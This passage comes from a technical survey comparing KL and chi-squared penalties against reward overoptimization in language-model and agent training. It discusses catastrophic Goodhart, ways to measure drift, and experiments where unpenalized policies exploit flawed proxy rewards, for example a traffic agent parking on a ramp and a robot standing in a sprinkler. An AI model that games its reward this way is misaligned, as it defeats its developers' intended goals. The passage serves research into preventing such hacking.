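| Reverse KL | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| Chi-squared | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.744 | 0.252 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| Reverse KL | 0.33 | 1.36 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.36 |
| Chi-squared | 0.065 | 1.36 | 0.202 | 0.783 | 0.016 | 0.75 |
| Reverse KL, best β | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.397 | 0.537 | 0.067 | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared, best β | 0.051 | 2.31 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.94 |

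At 0.1 nats, the choice of divergence hardly affects the average gold reward, because C is still rare under both policies. Reverse KL has made C 7.5 times as likely as before, and chi-squared has made it 4.3 times as likely. The choice would matter more if C were more harmful. If C's gold reward were −100, the average would be about −0.50 under reverse KL and −0.17 under chi-squared.

At a drift of 1.36 nats, chi-squared gives twice as much gold reward as reverse KL. Reverse KL makes C 123 times as likely as before, while chi-squared makes it 16 times as likely. Retuning β doesn't close the gap, because reverse KL's gold reward is at most 0.40. Equal drift therefore does not always mean equal gold reward, even when the policies are perfectly optimized and the baseline is fully tuned.

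Capping the proxy at 1 makes up the difference. B and C then get the same score, and reverse KL approaches a gold reward of 0.97 as β goes to zero. At 1.36 nats it earns 0.78, slightly more than chi-squared earns with the original proxy. No policy at that drift could earn more than about 0.80, which is what reverse KL would earn if trained directly on the gold reward. The cap leaves only two reward levels, so chi-squared and reverse KL give the same set of policies as β varies.

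Now suppose C's gold reward is +2, equal to its proxy reward. At 1.36 nats, reverse KL earns 0.85 and chi-squared 0.81. Reverse KL has to win here because the exponential tilt maximizes proxy reward at a given reverse KL, and proxy and gold are identical in this case. The cap limits the gold reward to 1.01 as β approaches zero, while the uncapped policy's reward approaches 2. At 1.36 nats, the two penalties tie when C's gold reward is about 1.66, so chi-squared can win even when C is the best response, as long as the proxy overrates it enough.

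Covariances explain why the two penalties behave so differently. For reverse KL, the derivative of average gold reward with respect to 1/β is the covariance of gold and proxy reward under the policy in training. As the policy produces more of C, that covariance shrinks and then turns negative, and overoptimization begins. Under chi-squared, while every response still has some probability,

E[gold] = E_ref[gold] + Cov_ref(gold, proxy) / (2β),

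where both terms on the right use the reference policy's probabilities. The covariance in the example is 0.085, and C's rarity keeps it positive. Gold reward therefore rises in a straight line as 1/β grows, and it starts to fall only after A has disappeared. From then on, the covariance among the remaining responses determines the slope. With millions of possible responses, some will reach zero early, so the straight line may be short.

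Huang and colleagues built a four-response example in which DPO does badly at every β. In that example, the reward model's mistake comes from missing data.

### When the highest rewards have heavy tails

In the example, the proxy reward never exceeds 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with no upper limit. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are not.

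If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove, there are policies with as high an average proxy reward as one likes and as small a reverse KL as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t for some constant c. Scale all other probabilities down evenly.
2. The probability c/t moves to rewards of at least t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more.
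3. The reverse KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Under an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the reverse KL no longer vanishes. For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c = 1. The reference policy earns more than 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand responses gains about 1.5 in average reward, with a reverse KL of only about 0.013 nats.

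Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If V is light-tailed, a policy that barely drifts from the reference policy must have almost the same average V. All of the enormous proxy gain is then error. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tuning β can't help, because the proxy reward minus β times the reverse KL has no maximum at any β.

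Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is instead light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper bound, then V grows without limit as β approaches zero. The tilt factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so under independence the policy tilts towards high V just as if there were no error.

Chi-squared changes the heavy-tailed case because it can limit how much proxy reward a policy gains. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average proxy reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If that standard deviation is finite, a large gain requires a large divergence. In the numerical example, the policy with a reverse KL of 0.013 has a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the bound gives no limit and chi-squared could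 fail too. Kwa and colleagues leave open whether another regularizer would solve the problem, but they show that it isn't confined to KL. If the error has a heavy enough tail, keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold also brings V back to its starting average as the threshold rises.

They then tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random text were too, partly because of one outlier.

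Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best one was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, but its KL divergence from Llama would exceed 13 nats. The exploit in the theorem instead gains a large reward with little KL divergence.

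These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for those two models, but they don't rule it out more generally. A sample of 30,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 10,000, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found can't establish whether the theorem applies either, because the theorem depends on how quickly scores grow as responses become less probable, and a single high score can't show that.

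Even when the theorem applies, training may not find the policies it describes. Kwa and colleagues think reward and drift would more likely both grow, which might still improve V. They see more danger in setups that hold reverse KL near a target value, where a policy could produce fewer good responses to offset the KL added by more extreme exploits. A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

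If reward models have light tails, Kwa and colleagues still had to explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. They favor the explanation that real errors depend on response quality. In their example, quality V is normal with mean 0, and the proxy adds normal noise only to mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, yet almost all of the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses. Under strong selection, V tends to 1, because selection also favors the best of the mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that the limit is 0, but V stops improving in either case.

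### Which reward errors make the choice matter

For any f-divergence, if two responses to a prompt have the same proxy reward, the optimal policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. The policy's expected gold reward therefore depends on the average gold reward of reference responses at each proxy score for each prompt. If a good and a bad response have the same score, changing f cannot change their relative probabilities.

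When this curve is a rising straight line, a reverse KL penalty gives the most gold reward at a given reverse KL, because maximizing the proxy is then the same as maximizing gold reward. This can be true even when the proxy is very noisy. For example, if V and the error are independent and normal, the average V at each proxy score follows a straight line, and a developer gains nothing by switching to chi-squared.

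Chi-squared does better when the curve rises through the middle scores and then flattens or turns down at the top. This happens when the proxy ranks ordinary responses correctly but overrates a few rare ones. Heavy-tailed, independent errors are an extreme case, because the highest scores carry almost no information about quality. The advantage also requires at least three reward levels and enough drift to make some rare responses many times more likely.

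Reward model errors in the middle of the range favor reverse KL. Suppose that B in the three-response example is instead a padded answer with a gold reward of 0, and C is an excellent one with a gold reward of 2. At 1.36 nats, reverse KL then earns 0.25 and chi-squared earns 0.03, because most of chi-squared's drift is toward the padded answer. A bias towards longer text could produce this pattern, while high-scoring gibberish resembles the rare exploit that chi-squared restrains. The same reward model may have both flaws.

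## How to measure drift when comparing regularizers

The three-response example compared policies at the same reverse KL, 1.36 nats. Comparing them at the same chi-squared divergence would have reversed one of the results. Neither divergence is a neutral measure, because a policy that exactly maximizes proxy reward minus a divergence penalty has the highest proxy reward of all policies with the same value of that divergence.

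### How the axis can decide the winner

The proof takes two lines. Let D be any divergence from the reference policy, and let π* maximize E_π[r] − β·D(π). Then, for every other policy π,

E_π[r] − β·D(π) ≤ E_π*[r] − β·D(π*),

so if D(π) = D(π*), then E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r].

On a plot of proxy reward against either reverse KL or chi-squared divergence, no method can rise above the exact optimum for that divergence.

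No similar result holds for gold reward. The first line is true because π* maximizes the penalized proxy, and it can fail when gold reward replaces r. Gold reward follows the proxy's ranking only to the extent that the proxy is accurate. The next table returns to the three-response example, in which C is the rare response with the highest proxy reward. It compares the chi-squared policy with β = 0.065 to two reverse KL policies, one matched to it by reverse KL and the other by chi-squared.

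| C's gold reward | Policies matched at | Gold reward, reverse KL penalty | Gold reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (proxy correct) | Reverse KL of 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| +2 (proxy correct) | Chi-squared of 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| −2 (proxy wrong) | Reverse KL of 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| −2 (proxy wrong) | Chi-squared of 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

When the proxy is correct, each penalty earns more gold reward than the other at equal values of its own divergence, so the winner depends entirely on how the developer measures drift. When C is an exploit, the chi-squared penalty earns more by either measure. A new penalty that earns more gold reward at equal reverse KL has therefore passed a harder test than one that does so at equal chi-squared.

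### Equal β is not equal drift

Some papers compare methods at the same β, but this doesn't match them on any measure. Suppose one response keeps its old probability and another has an implicit reward 4.6β higher. Under DPO, the second response becomes 100 times as likely as before. Under χPO, whose penalty adds chi-squared to reverse KL, it becomes only about 4.2 times as likely.

In the χPO experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and tracked its reverse KL from the reference over two passes through the data. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference than DPO did. They present this as evidence that chi-squared is both a stronger and a better regularizer, but the KL curves support only the first claim, since DPO with a larger β would also have stayed closer.

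Changing the loss can have this effect even when the divergence stays the same. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares several losses that all use DPO's log density ratios, on a summarization task with an 11-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. The squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others did best at about 10. But when pooled over all values of β and all checkpoints, the curves of win rate against KL looked similar, with similar peaks at similar drift. Comparing the losses at one shared β would have made one look better, even though the full curves hardly differed.

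### What each measure detects

The next table shows four measures of drift for four policies. The first two policies come from the three-response example. The third assigns zero probability to responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. The fourth raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in a thousand, as in the heavy-tailed example.

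| Measure | Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.33 | Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.065 | Abandons half the responses | Overproduces one rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.69 | 0.013 |
| Forward KL | 0.89 | 1.14 | infinite | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared | 17.8 | 5.5 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Largest density ratio | 123 | 16 | 2 | 1,000,000 |

Even between the first two policies, which one has drifted further depends on the measure. Forward KL is larger for the chi-squared policy, because that policy gives the ordinary response A less often.

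**Reverse KL** increases when the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. It increases only slightly when the policy stops producing some responses or produces an exploit only rarely, because it averages the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the policy's own output.

**Forward KL** averages over the reference policy's responses, so it detects those the trained policy has abandoned but barely changes in response to the exploit. It becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to any of the reference policy's responses, which can happen when training with chi-squared alone. Rafailov and colleagues approximated it by the average fall in the log probability of preferred responses from a held-out dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as this measure increased.

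Measurements from July 2026 show that forward and reverse KL can differ widely in practice. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems until its accuracy on a validation benchmark peaked. They made that peak policy the new reference, resumed training with reverse KL penalties of different strengths, and measured drift after another 100 steps. Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 1 greatly reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly. They conclude that the policy was concentrating on a narrow set of the reference policy's solutions. The two directions nearly agree when all density ratios are close to 1, so a large gap means that some ratios were far from 1. Measuring only reverse KL would have made the penalized policies look closer to the reference than they were. The measurements cover one model at one point in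 training, so other setups may show a smaller gap.

**Chi-squared** detects the exploit that both KL measures nearly miss. It also indicates how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to the trained policy, the property that motivated χPO. But it is only 1 when the policy stops producing half of all responses, and it is hard to estimate.

**The largest density ratio** gives the worst case. A developer who knew it could bound two of the other measures, because

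reverse KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared) ≤ log(largest density ratio).

The first step holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the second because an average is at most the maximum. The inequalities don't hold in reverse, as the rare exploit shows. Nobody can check every possible response, so the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum, and it tends to rise as the sample grows.

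**Drift in visited states** applies to agents that act in several steps. It compares how often two policies reach each state, such as a particular set of files on a computer, and some researchers have built penalties on it. Reverse KL can become large when an agent merely rewords its commands, even if no outcome changes. It grows by only 3.9 nats when an agent always takes a destructive action that the reference policy takes 2% of the time, although the agent ends up in very different states. To measure drift in visited states, developers must decide which differences between states matter, and they usually have to train another model to estimate the ratios between the two policies' visit frequencies. The measure adds little for a single answer to a prompt, because the final state is the answer itself.

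A developer can't tell from any of these measures whether a change is good or bad. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, targeted change can greatly alter the policy's behavior while adding little KL.

### Long responses and uneven prompts

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log density ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Some developers report this sum and others divide it by the number of tokens, and this choice can reverse a ranking of regularizers.

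Suppose a policy writes 100 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.05 per token, which sums to 5 nats. If it learns to write 400 tokens at the same rate, the sum rises to 20 nats while the average stays the same. If it instead adds 100 tokens of stock phrases that the reference policy would also have added at that point, the sum stays at 5 nats and the average halves. A method that encourages padding therefore appears to have drifted less when drift is measured by the average.

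Length has a much larger effect on chi-squared, because density ratios multiply across tokens. The coverage coefficient is one plus the chi-squared divergence. If every token independently contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the coefficient is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, for a 100-token response and about 300 million for a 400-token response. Two methods whose answers differ in length can therefore have very different chi-squared divergences even if they change each token's distribution by the same amount.

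Response length can also raise the gold reward, if the gold reward model or judge favors longer answers. Length then affects both axes of the plot, so a gap between two curves may only reflect a difference in average length. Reporting length beside each point helps, but a better check is to compare gold reward among responses of similar length.

Averaging over prompts can also hide large drift on a few of them. A policy with a reverse KL of 1 on 990 prompts and 101 on the other 10 has an average of 2, the same as a policy with 2 on every prompt. The first policy may have learned an exploit that works only on certain prompts.

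Gold reward is also uneven on individual prompts. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth rise and fall in gold reward appears only after averaging over many prompts.

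### Estimating chi-squared from samples

To estimate chi-squared, a developer can sample responses from the trained policy, average their density ratios and subtract one. The estimate is correct on average but can be useless at any practical sample size. For example, the policy that overproduces one rare response has a true chi-squared divergence of about 1,000, but a sample of 200 responses has an 82% chance of missing that response and giving an estimate of about zero. If the response appears once, its ratio of 1,000,000 raises the estimate to about 5,000, so no sample of that size can give an estimate near 1,000. Sampling from the reference policy would be worse, because it produces the response only once in a billion samples.

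Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found a similar problem with a real model. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. Averaging the log density ratios gave a reverse KL of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. A popular alternative estimator adds a term based on the inverse density ratio, the reference probability divided by the trained probability. This term should average to zero, but the estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The inverse ratio became enormous when the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model gave a much higher probability. The variance of the extra term is a chi-squared divergence with the roles of the two policies exchanged. The instability was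 worst for neutral and negative prompts, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical error.

For reverse KL, they offer a better method, which is to compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in a sampled response, then add up the results. This cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, and the estimate can never be negative. The method works because the logarithm turns a product of token ratios into a sum. It doesn't work for chi-squared, which averages the product itself.

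A developer can still get a stable estimate of a lower limit on chi-squared by capping every density ratio at, say, 1,000 before averaging. The upper percentiles of the log density ratio show whether a tail of unusual responses is forming. It also helps to report how much of the uncapped estimate comes from the largest ratio, because an estimate that comes mostly from one ratio is a poor guide to the true value.

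### When methods spend KL differently

Equal KL can mislead when comparing methods, and the strongest evidence comes from two ways of optimizing the same proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for similar improvement, and also overoptimized more slowly per unit of KL. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty.

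The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak in gold reward. It might look less efficient on the KL plot, but a developer who wanted the best final policy would choose it.

They calculated best-of-n's KL with the standard formula, which can greatly overstate it when a prompt has few distinct answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others are equally likely. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true value is about 1.4, because best-of-n almost always returns the second-best answer. For long responses that almost never repeat, the formula is close to exact. If it did overstate best-of-n's KL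 here, the true gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning would be even wider.

Policies trained with the same loss can have different win rates at equal reverse KL. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the IPO loss in two ways. The offline version learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. The online version repeatedly sampled new pairs from the policy in training, and a proxy preference model trained on the same fixed pairs chose the winner of each new pair. On all four datasets, the online version generally had a higher win rate at equal reverse KL and a higher peak win rate. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets.

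Like the experiment with a length penalty, this result contradicts the sceptic's general premise, and here the online and offline versions shared even the same loss and implicit divergence. Unequal tuning probably does not explain the result, because Tang and colleagues swept the hyperparameters of the offline version but used a single setting for the online one. But they did not test chi-squared, so the result is not evidence for it, and they measured drift only by reverse KL.

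One possible cause is where each method applies its penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that offline methods overoptimize more because they compute their regularization only on responses in the dataset. *Generalized Preference Optimization* gives some support for this. Near the reference policy, an offline loss acts roughly like a penalty on squared differences in log density ratio between the two responses in each dataset pair. The gradient of reverse KL has a similar form, but averages over the policy's own responses. In training runs with a large β, the offline penalty and reverse KL rose together, but with a small β they stopped moving together as the policy drifted. An offline method can thus keep its own penalty low while the policy moves far from the reference on responses that the dataset doesn't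 contain. χPO and DPO are both offline methods, so a developer has to measure their drift on fresh samples from the policy.

### A protocol for comparison

Comparing regularizers by their peaks doesn't require a drift axis, but claiming that one has a higher frontier does. The following protocol would make such a claim much harder to dismiss.

1. **Sweep β separately for each method.** Use the same starting model, prompts, proxy and gold measure, and extend each sweep until gold reward falls at both ends. The best β for one method says little about the range to search for another.
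2. **Plot full curves.** Save checkpoints throughout each run and show all of them, including those past the peak. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so they should not count as separate trials.
3. **Measure drift after training, in the same way for every method.** Sample fresh responses to the same held-out prompts. Report reverse KL from exact next-token sums, forward KL on a fixed set of reference responses, capped chi-squared, and the 99th percentile of the log density ratio.
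4. **Report length and spread.** Give whole-response and per-token drift, average response length, and the distribution of drift across prompts.
5. **Repeat every setting with several seeds, ideally five or more.** Huang and colleagues averaged their win rates over three seeds and their KL curves over two. With an ordinary KL estimator in the training loss, Amini and colleagues found that five runs with the same settings differed widely in both reward and KL.
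6. **Show uncertainty on both axes.** Interpolate each seed's curve to a common set of drift values before averaging, because runs at the same training step may have drifted by different amounts. Resample prompts as well as seeds to get the error bars, and choose the best checkpoints on different prompts from those used for the final scores.
7. **Start with the baseline's own axis.** If the new penalty earns more gold reward at equal reverse KL, check whether it also does so on the other axes. If the ranking changes with the axis, report both results and make no general claim about equal drift.

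## Head-to-head results when each penalty gets its best coefficient

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) followed part of this protocol in *Correlated Proxies*. They trained a language model against a flawed learned reward with either a chi-squared or a KL penalty, using the same nine coefficients for each penalty and five seeds per setting. They plotted gold reward against the coefficient rather than against drift, so their results can show whether one penalty reaches a higher peak reward or works over a wider range of coefficients, but not whether it earns more gold reward at the same drift.

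### Chi-squared against KL on a learned reward

The language-model experiment reuses Coste and colleagues' code and reference policy. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The proxy reward model has only 70 million parameters and was trained on AlpacaFarm's preference pairs. The gold reward comes from an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3. The policies are trained with PPO. The table gives the median gold reward over five seeds, plus or minus the standard deviation.

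| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

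The reference policy scored 16.37, and policies trained without any penalty scored 9.16 ± 0.80. With each penalty at its best coefficient, chi-squared improved on the reference policy by 0.57, and KL improved on it by 0.44. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that chi-squared produces a larger improvement than KL, the industry's standard penalty, and is more stable across seeds.

If the scores are roughly normal, the standard error of a median over five seeds is a little over half the standard deviation, or about 0.15 for KL and 0.04 for chi-squared. The gap of 0.13 between the two medians is therefore smaller than its uncertainty. It is also much smaller than the benefit of having a penalty at all, since the best KL setting scores 7.65 more than no penalty.

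The KL sweep is coarse near its peak. Gold reward jumps from 12.73 at a coefficient of 0.008 to 16.81 at 0.025, with no runs in between, and has started to fall by 0.08. A few more runs between 0.01 and 0.06 might have found a better or steadier KL policy. The chi-squared sweep has a similar jump just below its peak, so a finer grid could raise the best score for either penalty. However, chi-squared's second-best coefficient also scored slightly above the best KL result, so its lead does not depend on a single coefficient.

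Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers from the best-tuned policies with the reference policy's answers. Chi-squared had a median win rate of 52.8%, and its five seeds ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%. KL had a median of 51.5%, but its five seeds ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one run collapsed. The two penalties' best runs were nearly tied. A one-in-five chance of collapse would matter a lot to a developer who can train only one model. But one failure in ten runs is weak evidence of a difference, because if both penalties failed equally often, a single failure would still be a KL run half the time.

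The collapsed run also casts doubt on the gold reward. The five KL seeds have a median gold reward of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none of them can have scored below about 16.0. If GPT-4o-mini judged the same five runs, then a policy that lost 88% of its comparisons got nearly the same gold reward as the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit the gold reward model too, so they did not train a policy directly on it for comparison.

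The clearest difference in the table is that chi-squared tolerates a wider range of coefficients. It beat the reference policy at five coefficients spanning a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two, about a factor of three apart. This fits the formulas for the optimal policies. When the coefficient is cut to a third, a response's density ratio under reverse KL is roughly cubed, while under chi-squared only its distance from 1 triples. A coefficient that is somewhat too small therefore does much more damage under KL. One that is too large does little harm under either penalty, since even at 0.8 both stayed within 0.25 of the reference policy.

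### Which KL penalty the baseline used

The baseline in this experiment may not have been reverse KL as developers normally apply it. Instead of subtracting the log density ratio from each response's reward, Laidlaw and colleagues added a term to the PPO loss for each sampled response. With u for the density ratio and λ for the coefficient, the terms are

chi-squared: λ( u + 1/u − 2 )

KL: λ( log u + 1/u − 1 ).

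Both terms have the right average because 1/u averages to 1 over the trained policy's own responses, which leaves the chi-squared divergence in one case and reverse KL in the other. But training follows the gradient of the loss, which can be wrong even when the average is right. Changing the policy also changes which responses it samples, and differentiating these terms on a fixed set of samples omits that effect.

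The gradient of the KL term for one response is λ(1 − 1/u) times the gradient of log π. Averaged over the policy's responses, the gradient of log π is zero, so the 1 contributes nothing. The remaining part, −1/u times the gradient of log π, averages to the gradient of forward KL. The same calculation for the chi-squared term gives the gradient of forward KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. So if the training code differentiates the terms as written and applies no other penalty, the experiment compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and chi-squared, and never tested reverse KL. (PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates, so this is exact only for the first update on a batch.)

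The difference would matter most for exploits. For a response that has become 100 times as likely, the multiplier on the gradient of log π should be log 100, or 4.6, under reverse KL. In the baseline's KL term it is only 0.99, and it can never exceed 1 however likely the response becomes. In the chi-squared term it is about 100. A penalty that grows so little would need a much larger coefficient than chi-squared to prevent collapse, and in the sweep the baseline needed one about 30 times as large. Properly implemented reverse KL should restrain exploits better than this baseline, so the small gap between the two peaks is even weaker evidence against reverse KL.

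The 1/u in both terms is also a possible source of noise, as it was in the unstable estimator that Amini and colleagues tested.

### Agents in simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same comparison in four environments in which an agent acts over many steps. In each, the agent trains on a proxy reward that leaves out or distorts part of the true reward:

- **Traffic.** The agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. An unpenalized agent parks on the ramp forever, so that the highway traffic never has to slow down.
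- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions.
- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracks the patient's health, but the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered and the proxy reward is high.

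They tuned the training settings so that agents without a penalty would exploit the proxy in every environment. They then applied each divergence in three ways, comparing the agent with a base policy by the actions it takes in each state, by the states it visits, or by both together. These are all the same for a language model that gives a single answer, so the language-model experiment had only one version. The table gives median true reward over five seeds at the best coefficient, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

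| Penalty on | Divergence | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Actions | KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| States | Chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| States | KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
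| States and actions | Chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| States and actions | KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Base policy | – | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | – | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |

Chi-squared wins in the gridworld, provided the penalty covers visited states. The full results include a KL setting with a reward of 7.62, better than the one in the table, but chi-squared still leads by about 1.5, many times the spread between seeds. The base policy is a good policy that takes a random action 10% of the time, and the sprinkler lies down a narrow corridor, so the base policy probably seldom reaches it. If so, the sprinkler is a rare outcome that the proxy overrates, and in theory chi-squared restrains this kind of error best.

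Results in the other environments are mixed. In the traffic environment, chi-squared has the best overall result, at −1.15 against −1.25 for KL. With the penalty on states, KL has a median of −1.34 there, but its standard deviation of 22.6 means that at least one seed did far worse. In the pandemic environment, KL has the best overall result, though with a larger spread than chi-squared. With the penalty on actions alone, KL is slightly ahead in three of the four environments, and no gap is much larger than the spread between seeds.

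The glucose results depend far more on what the penalty compares than on the divergence. Penalizing differences in states and actions, instead of actions alone, gained 27,200 points under chi-squared and 24,500 under KL. Replacing KL with chi-squared then gained only 1,300 more. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step takes similar actions, but the small changes add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone stays small in this case, whichever divergence it uses, and neither divergence beat the base policy with such a penalty.

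Chi-squared's tolerance for a wider range of coefficients doesn't extend to glucose control either. With the penalty on states and actions, both divergences beat the base policy over a fivefold range of tested coefficients. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 14 coefficients for KL and 7 for chi-squared in three of the four environments.

A penalty on visited states needs an estimate of how much more often the agent reaches a state than the base policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. In a check on glucose control, its estimates were close to the exact ratios. But Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the discriminator's loss in traffic stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, which is the loss of a network that gives even odds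 to every input (2 log 2). They got the loss of their own discriminator below 0.2 by training it more per step. The original traffic results may therefore reflect poor estimates of both divergences, so chi-squared's small lead there is weak evidence that it is the better penalty.

Liu and colleagues also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each coefficient, which a developer would not have. Liu and colleagues' method trains a policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. In the same five environments, it beat the chi-squared method on worst-case reward. But its objective contains a chi-squared term, and the baselines they list include no KL penalty, so the result doesn't help decide between chi-squared and KL penalties.

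Chi-squared can also cause numerical problems in training. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the penalty from the discriminator because training crashed with numerical errors without the cap. A cap ten times larger or smaller made little difference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for its variant of DPO when chi-squared regularization is added, but the researchers noticed that this can make the algorithm numerically unstable. Their main experiments, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, do not compare divergences, so this instability is hard to compare with the steadier chi-squared runs on the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

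### Different losses at equal drift

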